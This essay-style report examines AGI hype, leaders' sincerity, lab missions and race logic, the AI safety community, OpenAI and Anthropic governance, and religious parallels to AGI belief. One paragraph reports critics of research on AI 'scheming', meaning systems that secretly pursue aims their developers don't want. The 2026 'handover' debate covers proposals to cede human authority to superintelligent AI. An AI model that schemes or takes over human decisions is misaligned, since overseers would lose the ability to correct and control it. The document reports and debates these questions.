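*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the harsher charge that leaders engage in "deep hype" by promising to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future. Ordinary hype is short-lived because the product often disappoints and attention moves on. The promises of deep hype are "nearly impossible to verify in the present", and money and attention keep coming in the meantime. Vagueness helps because people can always redefine a technology that is supposed to do everything, whereas everyone can see when a drug like insulin doesn't work.

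Belsunces Gonçalves says that AI company leaders make the case for AGI with "sociotechnical fictions". These are metaphors, scenarios and prototypes that make a machine seem real before it exists, and audiences don't recognise them as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. Amodei's description of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" fits this definition well. Venture capitalists are a natural audience, since their business is to back companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously.

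But some of the promises are easy to check. In late 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* forecast that AI would soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks, and that it would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By November 2026, METR's time horizon had reached about a working week. That month, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) mentioned an Anthropic breakthrough on a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem, a larger discovery than OpenAI had forecast for that year.

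Amodei also defined powerful AI by a list of abilities that anyone can check, and he thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. He said it would prove unsolved theorems, which AI now does, and work alone for hours, days or weeks, which the best models can do some of the time. He also said it would surpass the most capable people at everything a person can do remotely on a computer, which AI still can't do, as the tests by Mollick and Epoch AI showed.

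Other promises are as slippery as Belsunces Gonçalves says. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) takes its headline from the best-known line of Altman's essay. Two thousand days from the essay's publication ends in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, but Altman added that it might take longer, so no date would prove him wrong. Amodei gives medicine five to ten years, but that period begins only once powerful AI exists, and people could argue for a long time about when that happened. He admits in a footnote that even if researchers double the human lifespan in that period, they may not know it yet.

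The charge of deep hype therefore fits leaders' claims about what AGI will do for civilisation much better than their claims about the models. But leaders who were right about the models' progress in mathematics will seem more credible about poverty and democracy, even though nobody has yet been able to test those promises.

### Salesmanship or sincerity?

Chief executives may simply be writing these essays for investors and regulators. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler thought the most interesting question about Altman's essay was "why now?", and pointed out that OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion at the time. A high valuation looks reasonable to investors who believe AGI is inevitable, and regulators may hesitate to restrict it if they believe it will cure diseases.

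Barkett accepts this explanation but calls it incomplete, because an executive who writes such an essay also becomes the kind of person the public expects to steer the future. Disclosure rules might deal with advertising, but they would do little about this kind of authority. Barkett's idea is plausible, but it depends on how the public responds, which Barkett didn't study.

Signalling does not easily explain Amodei's warnings, which could frighten customers and invite regulation. Its defenders can answer that fear also works as marketing. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. But if hopeful and frightening essays both count as marketing, it is hard to imagine an essay that would be evidence against the signalling explanation.

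Alternatively, Altman and Amodei may mean what they write. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, calls his predictions guesses, and invites specialists to improve on them. Several forecasts about the models' abilities have since come true. Private documents also suggest that the ambition is at least partly sincere. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman already treated AI as unstoppable. Mills reports that an old Anthropic slide, which came out in a lawsuit, used the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" for the better future the company had in mind. The slide may have been a joke, and it conflicts with Amodei's dislike of religious language, but it doesn't read like publicity meant to calm regulators.

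These explanations are compatible. Both men probably believe most of what they wrote, and a big funding round is also a good moment to say it. But sincerity shouldn't reassure the public much, since people with a lot of money at stake can convince themselves of what suits them.

### Who will be in charge?

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders began to argue in public about how much people would still decide once AI was far smarter than they were, which the 2024 essays had left vague. In October, Dean Ball, who runs OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry had largely accepted that AI would replace humans as the driving force of society because they thought it was inevitable, not because they agreed it was good. OpenAI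 published a version of the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls talking to an employee of a big lab who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule over people, but could not see "any other option for where humanity will go" once superintelligence arrived. The employee said this casually, and added that it was better than everyone dying.

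On November 25 Mills connected Anthropic to the idea that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees there had come to agree with it. The argument resembles the one for self-driving cars: if AI prevents deaths better than any person can, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational and perhaps unethical. Critics see a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

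Mills also cites Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills cites too, Amodei imagines an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people. But he offers this as one of several possibilities, all with "tons of possible problems". Elsewhere in the essay, he says that governments shouldn't turn their economic policy over to an AI, but he also suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries grow.

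Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views about letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

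His distinction makes sense for cars, but it gets harder to apply as the tasks become more important. Setting interest rates is both a task and part of governing a country. The same goes for fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei has said democracies may eventually need if their adversaries deploy them first.

Amodei also attacked his rivals, accusing them of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, sided with him against the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The two sides' stated positions are very close. Altman had called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing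 it governance.

All of them had reasons to want the public's trust at the time. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their first-day trading price on the day Amodei replied. Mills found that some AI leaders were privately frustrated because they feared that talk of a handover was feeding a political backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, had cited Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

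Amodei went beyond slogans in one respect when he named limits he might accept, including limits on using AI to build its successors. He had already proposed ways to pace development. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most company leaders have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, not building superintelligence, and none of the executives in this dispute proposed it.

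## How does a mission hold an AI laboratory together?

AI laboratories need thousands of researchers and engineers to build AGI, and most of those people could earn a good living elsewhere. A mission, meaning a purpose beyond profit that an organisation says it exists to serve, helps laboratories recruit and keep them. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

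Pay still matters. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was a new nonprofit. But Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times as large, so the mission at least let OpenAI hire him for less.

Leaders can also use a mission to justify long hours, secrecy and exceptions to their own principles. OpenAI initially promised to share its research. In January 2016, a month after the launch, Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing was still the right strategy for a while, partly "for recruitment purposes".

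OpenAI then did roughly what Sutskever had described. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the danger of misuse. A year later it sold access to GPT-3 and kept the model's workings secret, as Murray and Andhov (2026) recount in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. OpenAI justified both openness and secrecy by the same mission, which suggests that the mission had little influence on which one it chose.

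Secrecy can also serve ordinary business interests. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former employee told Transformer that OpenAI had an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts. According to the former employee, these staff mostly commented on how the work would look, and people who expected a refusal no longer started certain projects. This is one anonymous account, and many companies without a grand mission also vet what their staff publish.

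### Charisma, pay grades and callings

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's authority. They may follow tradition, respect legal rules and the offices those rules create, or believe that a leader has exceptional gifts and a mission to carry out. He called the last of these charismatic authority. It is powerful but unstable, since the leader has to keep succeeding, and sooner or later the followers want salaries, careers and some idea of who will take over. The group then writes rules and creates offices, a change Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

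OpenAI's Charter soon became part of its routine, giving managers a way to assess employees' belief in the mission. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI had written the Charter into its pay scale. Employees at one level had to understand and internalise it, and those at a much higher level had to hold their colleagues to it.

Weber also traced the idea of work as a calling to Protestants who saw an ordinary trade as a duty to God. The sociologist Carolyn Chen argues in *Work Pray Code* that work is now replacing religion for highly skilled American professionals. She interviewed more than 100 people in Silicon Valley and concluded that they were finding their souls at work rather than selling them, according to KQED's *How Big Tech Turned Work Into a Religion*.

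Employers encourage this. Some hire coaches who help senior leaders align their "authentic selves" with the company's mission and treat their work as a calling, as Chen explains in Publishers Weekly's *Is Work Replacing Religion in America?* Others offer yoga, massages and spiritual practice as perks. *Work Pray Code* (2024), The Banner's review of Chen's book, reports that she calls this "corporate maternalism" and that it is meant to prevent burnout in workplaces where 14-hour days can be standard.

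In The Christian Science Monitor's *If ‘work is the new religion,’ does society lose out?*, Chen says that companies demand more of skilled workers than they did 50 or 60 years ago but also give them more, including identity, belonging and purpose. A worker who gets all of that from an employer has a lot to lose by falling out with it. Cecelia, one of Chen's interviewees, gladly immersed herself in her company until she had a "crisis of faith".

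Chen's 2022 book covers technology companies in general, so it doesn't show how AI researchers in particular feel about their jobs. Interviews also can't measure how much harder a mission makes people work. Still, AI labs should find it easier than most employers to offer a calling, because a lab whose staff expect AGI within a few years can tell them that their work this month may affect everybody who will ever live. A company that sells advertising software has to work harder to persuade its engineers that they are serving humanity.

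### "Better us than them"

That belief doesn't by itself tell anyone to build AGI. The usual argument for joining the race needs several more assumptions:

1. Somebody will build AGI fairly soon, whatever we do.
2. The outcome depends a lot on who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the people who would otherwise win.
4. We can reach the front of the race and still be careful when we get there.

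OpenAI's founders used this argument against Google, as Altman's 2015 email to Musk shows. In court in 2026, Altman gave a related reason for having resisted Musk's attempts to gain more control of OpenAI. He said the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

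Anthropic's seven founders then applied much the same reasoning to OpenAI, which they left to build a company that put safety more clearly first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). They also had an argument that doesn't depend on winning. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic wrote that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success pays for them. It also wanted to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safe, and thought rivals would only take notice of a company that was technically and commercially viable.

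There is some evidence for the race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks. Those two companies might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for such commitments.

One objection is that every new entrant speeds up the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless lab has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds AGI first, and a careful lab has a 10% chance. If the careful lab enters and has a one-in-four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But the extra competition may make both labs hurry. If hurrying adds three percentage points to the risk at each lab, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out.

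Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this problem in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, using a mathematical model in which teams could go faster by skimping on safety. Adding more teams could increase the danger, and so could letting each team know how well its rivals were doing. The model doesn't establish how large the effect is in reality, but it shows that a team's good intentions aren't enough to make its entry helpful.

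Events after ChatGPT fit the objection well. In February 2023 Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google merged its two main AI labs that April. So OpenAI, which its founders had started partly to stop Google from getting to AGI first, gave Google a strong reason to hurry.

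Anthropic's defenders can point out that the race had already begun by 2021, and that one more lab made less difference than the first two. Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research, but OpenAI started the chatbot boom that November anyway. For people inside the labs, this is probably the best evidence that restraint by one company achieves little, though it is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the companies setting the pace.

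*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the document Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It also prefers an industry-wide slowdown to slowing down alone. When the shares began trading in November, Amodei compared AI's recent acceleration to a car that once went 60 miles per hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic's approach to pacing was to drive at perhaps 90, which would be a real sacrifice but still 50 percent faster than before.

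It is also suspiciously easy for a lab's founders to assume they will be more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders thought this about Google, Anthropic's founders thought it about OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI to compete with both. They can't all have been right about their rivals. Transformer describes the argument as a promise by the "Good Guys" to build dangerous technology quickly before the "Bad Guys" do.

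### The community behind the labs

Many people encounter these arguments in the AI safety community before they work at a lab. This community is a network of researchers, funders and online forums concerned with preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of its money and many of its members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

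Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published the best-known study of this community in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, a study based on observing a group's practices. The team studied how the community sustains itself through its social life, ideas and organisations. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where this happens.

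The first site is online community-building, which includes forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who wants to do good, joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which advises people on "high-impact careers", help newcomers along this route.

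The second site is forecasting. Members estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to be disastrous, and these estimates help people decide what to work on and what to fund. The third site is research papers, many of which circulate online without going through a journal. The last is prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions. In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views about the future of AI. The fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, closed that November when his exchange went bankrupt.

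Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. A forecast gives a student a reason to change careers, and the student then writes papers that inform the next forecast. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they take their shared assumptions with them. None of this is sinister in itself, since most academic fields also train newcomers, publish papers and award prizes, but it is unusual for so few funders to pay for so much of it.

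Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. A small circle of similar donors pays for much of the training of new researchers. Transformer also reports that one of these training programmes, MATS, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier and is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published this criticism of the community's insularity.

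The social ties are just as close. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded a research centre from which METR later grew, and became head of safety at the American government's AI testing centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer reports that researchers in the San Francisco area typically have friends, colleagues and partners at the labs whose work they are supposed to examine.

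Critics worry that people in such a small community can mistake groupthink for truth. One group of researchers quoted by Transformer looked at studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. They found that a small set of overlapping authors, all from a tight-knit circle that expects AGI soon, had written most of the papers. They argued that people sincerely worried about rogue AI may see it too readily in ambiguous results, and compared this with the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes about 50 years ago. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

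Members mostly reply that they don't have time for the alternative. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who used to work at OpenAI, says that somebody who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who has recently been hiring, finds it much easier to recruit people he already knows than to vet strangers from the internet. Academic peer review has its own problems, as some overworked reviewers now hand the job to ChatGPT.

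This is a good reason to publish quickly, but a poor reason to talk mainly to friends. To join the AI Alignment Forum, for instance, researchers must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor sympathetic to the field, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

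Many members of the effective altruism community question themselves. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with people in effective altruism and related fields. One interviewee said that "everybody is self-taught" and that critics had been right to complain about it, though people had largely made up for it since. Another called the expected values used to justify work on the far future "kind of like magic numbers". So the community does hear criticism, but mostly from people who already accept much of its outlook. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers document and share their work so that outsiders can check it, which would help without delaying the work by months.

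### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, two members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and didn't have to put investors first. OpenAI had written in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

On November 17, 2023, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and a fourth director fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened in a letter to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever changed his mind and signed the letter too. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

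Both sides appealed to the mission. The employees complained in their letter that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had a point, because the Charter set out a duty to humanity and included no commitment to keep the company alive. But the employees could reasonably think that a ruined OpenAI would leave AGI to somebody worse. This was the "better us than them" argument again, which the staff now used against the directors, who were responsible for protecting the mission.

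In Weber's terms, the directors had legal authority and Altman had followers. But the letter doesn't prove that he had much charisma. OpenAI's staff were about to get a chance to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and his dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft had also promised them jobs, and being one of the few who didn't sign would have been uncomfortable. Murray and Andhov conclude that "commercial interests prevailed", which fairly describes the outcome. Loyalty, money and the mission all gave employees a reason to sign, so the signatures don't show which mattered most.

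### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI began changing its structure in 2019 because it needed money. That year it created a subsidiary whose investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft eventually invested more than $13 billion.

In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced this arrangement. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The new structure removed the cap on investors' profits and gave the Foundation 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

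The Foundation kept special rights, including the power to appoint the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, those directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Murray and Andhov think that the Foundation controls the company "in form", but that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The Foundation also has more to spend on good causes when the company's shares go up, so even the charity has a financial reason to want growth.

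Musk thought the change was a betrayal. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he wanted a court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to charity. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he hadn't been able to control it. Neither side seemed to be acting only for humanity's benefit, since Musk owned a competitor and Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

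On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

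The court therefore never decided whether the founders' early exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it. The verdict neither cleared OpenAI of abandoning its mission nor found it at fault. Murray and Andhov conclude from the case that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's promises. The attorneys general were better placed, and they had already negotiated the terms of the restructuring.

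### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they chose a different structure for their own company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain why that matters. Musk's offer was so far above advisers' valuation of Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Gadinis as saying that a public benefit charter is supposed to prevent this situation.

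But such a charter only permits directors to put the public first, and the public can't remove directors who don't. Anthropic acknowledged this gap in 2023 when it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust would elect one of the five directors at first, rising in stages to three, a majority.

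Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Without them, outsiders couldn't tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked.

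The October 2026 filing supplied many of the details of Anthropic's share structure. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the Trust elects. The public can buy Class A shares, but these never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. Anthropic warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

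Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control of the company. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $25 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, when the company was valued at $1.75 trillion. The pledges weaken the founders' financial motive to put profit first but don't spread power, since any four founders can decide how to cast the controlling vote.

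The founders' share expires once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. This arrangement resembles Weber's account of authority that belongs at first to particular people and later passes to an office with rules for filling it. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the Trust to take over once enough of them have gone.

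The Trust's membership has also changed. Its first five members included Christiano and the interim head of an effective altruism organisation. By October 2026 one seat was empty and the other four belonged to a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. These trustees are less likely to share the safety community's blind spots, but they may find it harder to tell when Anthropic's researchers are wrong about a dangerous model.

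Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion from its share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It now has far more investors to satisfy. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The public has not yet seen the Trust overrule Anthropic's leaders on an expensive decision.

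If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei, they could elect a majority of the board, and the board could fire him. OpenAI's directors got only as far as firing their chief executive in 2023. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders and employees together have enough votes to overrule the Trust. The employees, many of whom would own a lot of stock, would then have to decide whether the trustees or the founders better represented the mission.

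## In what ways does belief in AGI resemble a religion?

Critics compare belief in AGI to religion, and insiders sometimes do too. Brockman, for example, called AGI a "spiritual concept". Whether the comparison is right depends on how religion is defined, and scholars of religion have never agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* sorts their definitions into two main kinds.

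A substantive definition of religion requires belief in a special kind of reality. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor required only "belief in spiritual beings". That left out forms of Buddhism without gods, so later scholars added impersonal cosmic orders such as karma and the Dao. A functional definition depends on what beliefs and practices do for people, regardless of what those people believe in. The sociologist Émile Durkheim counted as religion any system of practices that unites people into a single moral community, and the theologian Paul Tillich counted whatever concern organises a person's values.

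Belief in AGI fails Tylor's test, because AGI would be a machine rather than a spiritual being. It does better on the functional tests. The AI safety community has shared values, meeting places and firm ideas about what its members should do with their lives, so Durkheim might have recognised it as a religion. Tillich's test could give different results for two colleagues if one had reorganised their life around AGI and the other had come for the salary.

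But passing a functional test doesn't show much, since Marxism, nationalism and even celebrity fandom can pass too. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used a stricter test, which requires both a way of life and a picture of how all of reality is ordered. Most people at AI labs probably don't have a picture of reality that depends on AGI. Kurzweil comes closer, because he thinks a law of accelerating returns governs both evolution and technology.

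### Three elements of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) compared popular books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. His main examples of the popular books were by Kurzweil and the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. He found three elements in both kinds of writing.

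The first similarity is alienation. The ancient writers felt out of place in a world where evil made good people suffer, while Moravec and Kurzweil felt let down by their own bodies, which learn slowly, forget things and die. The second is a new world. The ancient writers expected God to establish a heavenly kingdom, and the AI authors expected a virtual world full of superintelligent machines. The third is a transformed body. Paul promised believers glorified bodies fit for the kingdom, and Moravec and Kurzweil promised that people would upload their minds into computers and live as long as somebody kept a copy.

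Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that both groups thought the outcome was certain, whether because of God's plan or evolution. Both also expected the dead to return, in the AI version as simulations good enough to count as the same people. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, write that the order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final new world arrives, while in Moravec's future, robots make life on Earth comfortable before biological life gives way to machines.

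Some of the AI authors don't fit this pattern. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Japan is another exception. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. People included these robots in their existing religions, without anyone having to leave a body behind. Geraci takes this as evidence that a society's religious background affects the stories its engineers tell, which seems right, though a comparison of two cultures can't rule out other causes.

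Moravec and Kurzweil wrote their main books before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. The people who run today's labs match Geraci's three elements unevenly.

Alienation is the weakest match. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes to fix everyday problems that people think of as "immutable parts of the human condition". He also has a personal reason to hurry. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of an illness that became far more curable within a few years. But wanting to cure diseases is normal for someone trained in biology, and Amodei shows little of Moravec's disgust at having a biological brain.

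Belief in AGI most resembles a religion in its promise of a new world. Altman wrote in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", with a hugely better world on the other side. This is close to the apocalyptic pattern, in which a better world follows a time of trial. But both men describe a fairly earthly paradise. Altman expects people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, and Amodei rejects the idea of an instant transformation because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

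AI leaders differ on transforming the human body. Amodei wants people to live much longer and control their own biology. He does not say that uploading minds is impossible, but he avoids the subject because it makes readers take the discussion less seriously. In 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that Altman had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading by a method that would have killed its customers. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said. Musk's company Neuralink, which puts implants in people's brains, is closer to Warwick's version. Some AI leaders therefore still hope to escape the body, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions this in its mission.

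Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, uses a looser pattern with six steps: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by alignment researchers, and a utopia. Predictions about AI fit this pattern, but so do many other stories. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, which is also the plot of several films. Geraci's comparison is more informative because few stories outside religion promise people new bodies. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, also thinks the parallel casts some doubt on the predictions, but whether it does is a separate question from whether the parallel exists.

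### Salvation and spirits

While Geraci studied books, the cultural sociologist Stef Aupers went to Silicon Valley for four months in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people who worked on AI, virtual reality and other new technologies. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he recalls finding two quite different religious attitudes.

Some people saw technology as a means of salvation. A programmer who called himself "Reason" told Aupers, "Everybody who wants to become a god will become a god!" Kurzweil has the same hope, which depends on confidence that engineers can solve any problem, including death.

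Others felt that technology was already out of their control. Programmers who had worked for companies such as Apple and Microsoft described software as unpredictable, even alive, with "a spirit of its own". A software designer in Sunnyvale expected future AIs to be too complex for anyone to understand, so that people would have to treat them as their ancestors treated spirits: "You make bargains. You talk to it." Aupers explains this with the work of Bronislaw Malinowski, an anthropologist who lived in the Trobriand Islands during the First World War. Malinowski noticed that the islanders used no magic when fishing in the safe lagoon but a great deal on the dangerous open sea. He thought people turn to magic when they depend on something they cannot understand or control.

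The designer's prediction has held up. People now talk to AI systems all day, and experienced users swap tips on how to phrase a request. Amodei writes that training a model is "more akin to 'growing' something than 'building' it". Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, wrote in 2025 that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". An engineer can say such things without religious awe, since developers can't fully explain what their models do. But Aupers's distinction helps explain why one small industry produces both ecstatic believers, who expect to become gods and so have every reason to hurry, and frightened ones, who expect to meet a god and may prefer to wait.

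Aupers acknowledges that the evidence for a religion of technology is "overly anecdotal". His interviews are also 25 years old, and interviews with forty people can show that an attitude exists but not how common it is.

### A thousand years of engineers

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced these hopes to the early Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers began to treat the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Noble followed the idea through monasteries and Francis Bacon's plans for science to nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI, which he saw as a search for an immortal mind. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, call AI the latest chapter in Noble's history. They also point to the more recent influence of California's countercultural experiments, such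 as the spiritual retreat at the Esalen Institute, which surrounded Silicon Valley as it grew up.

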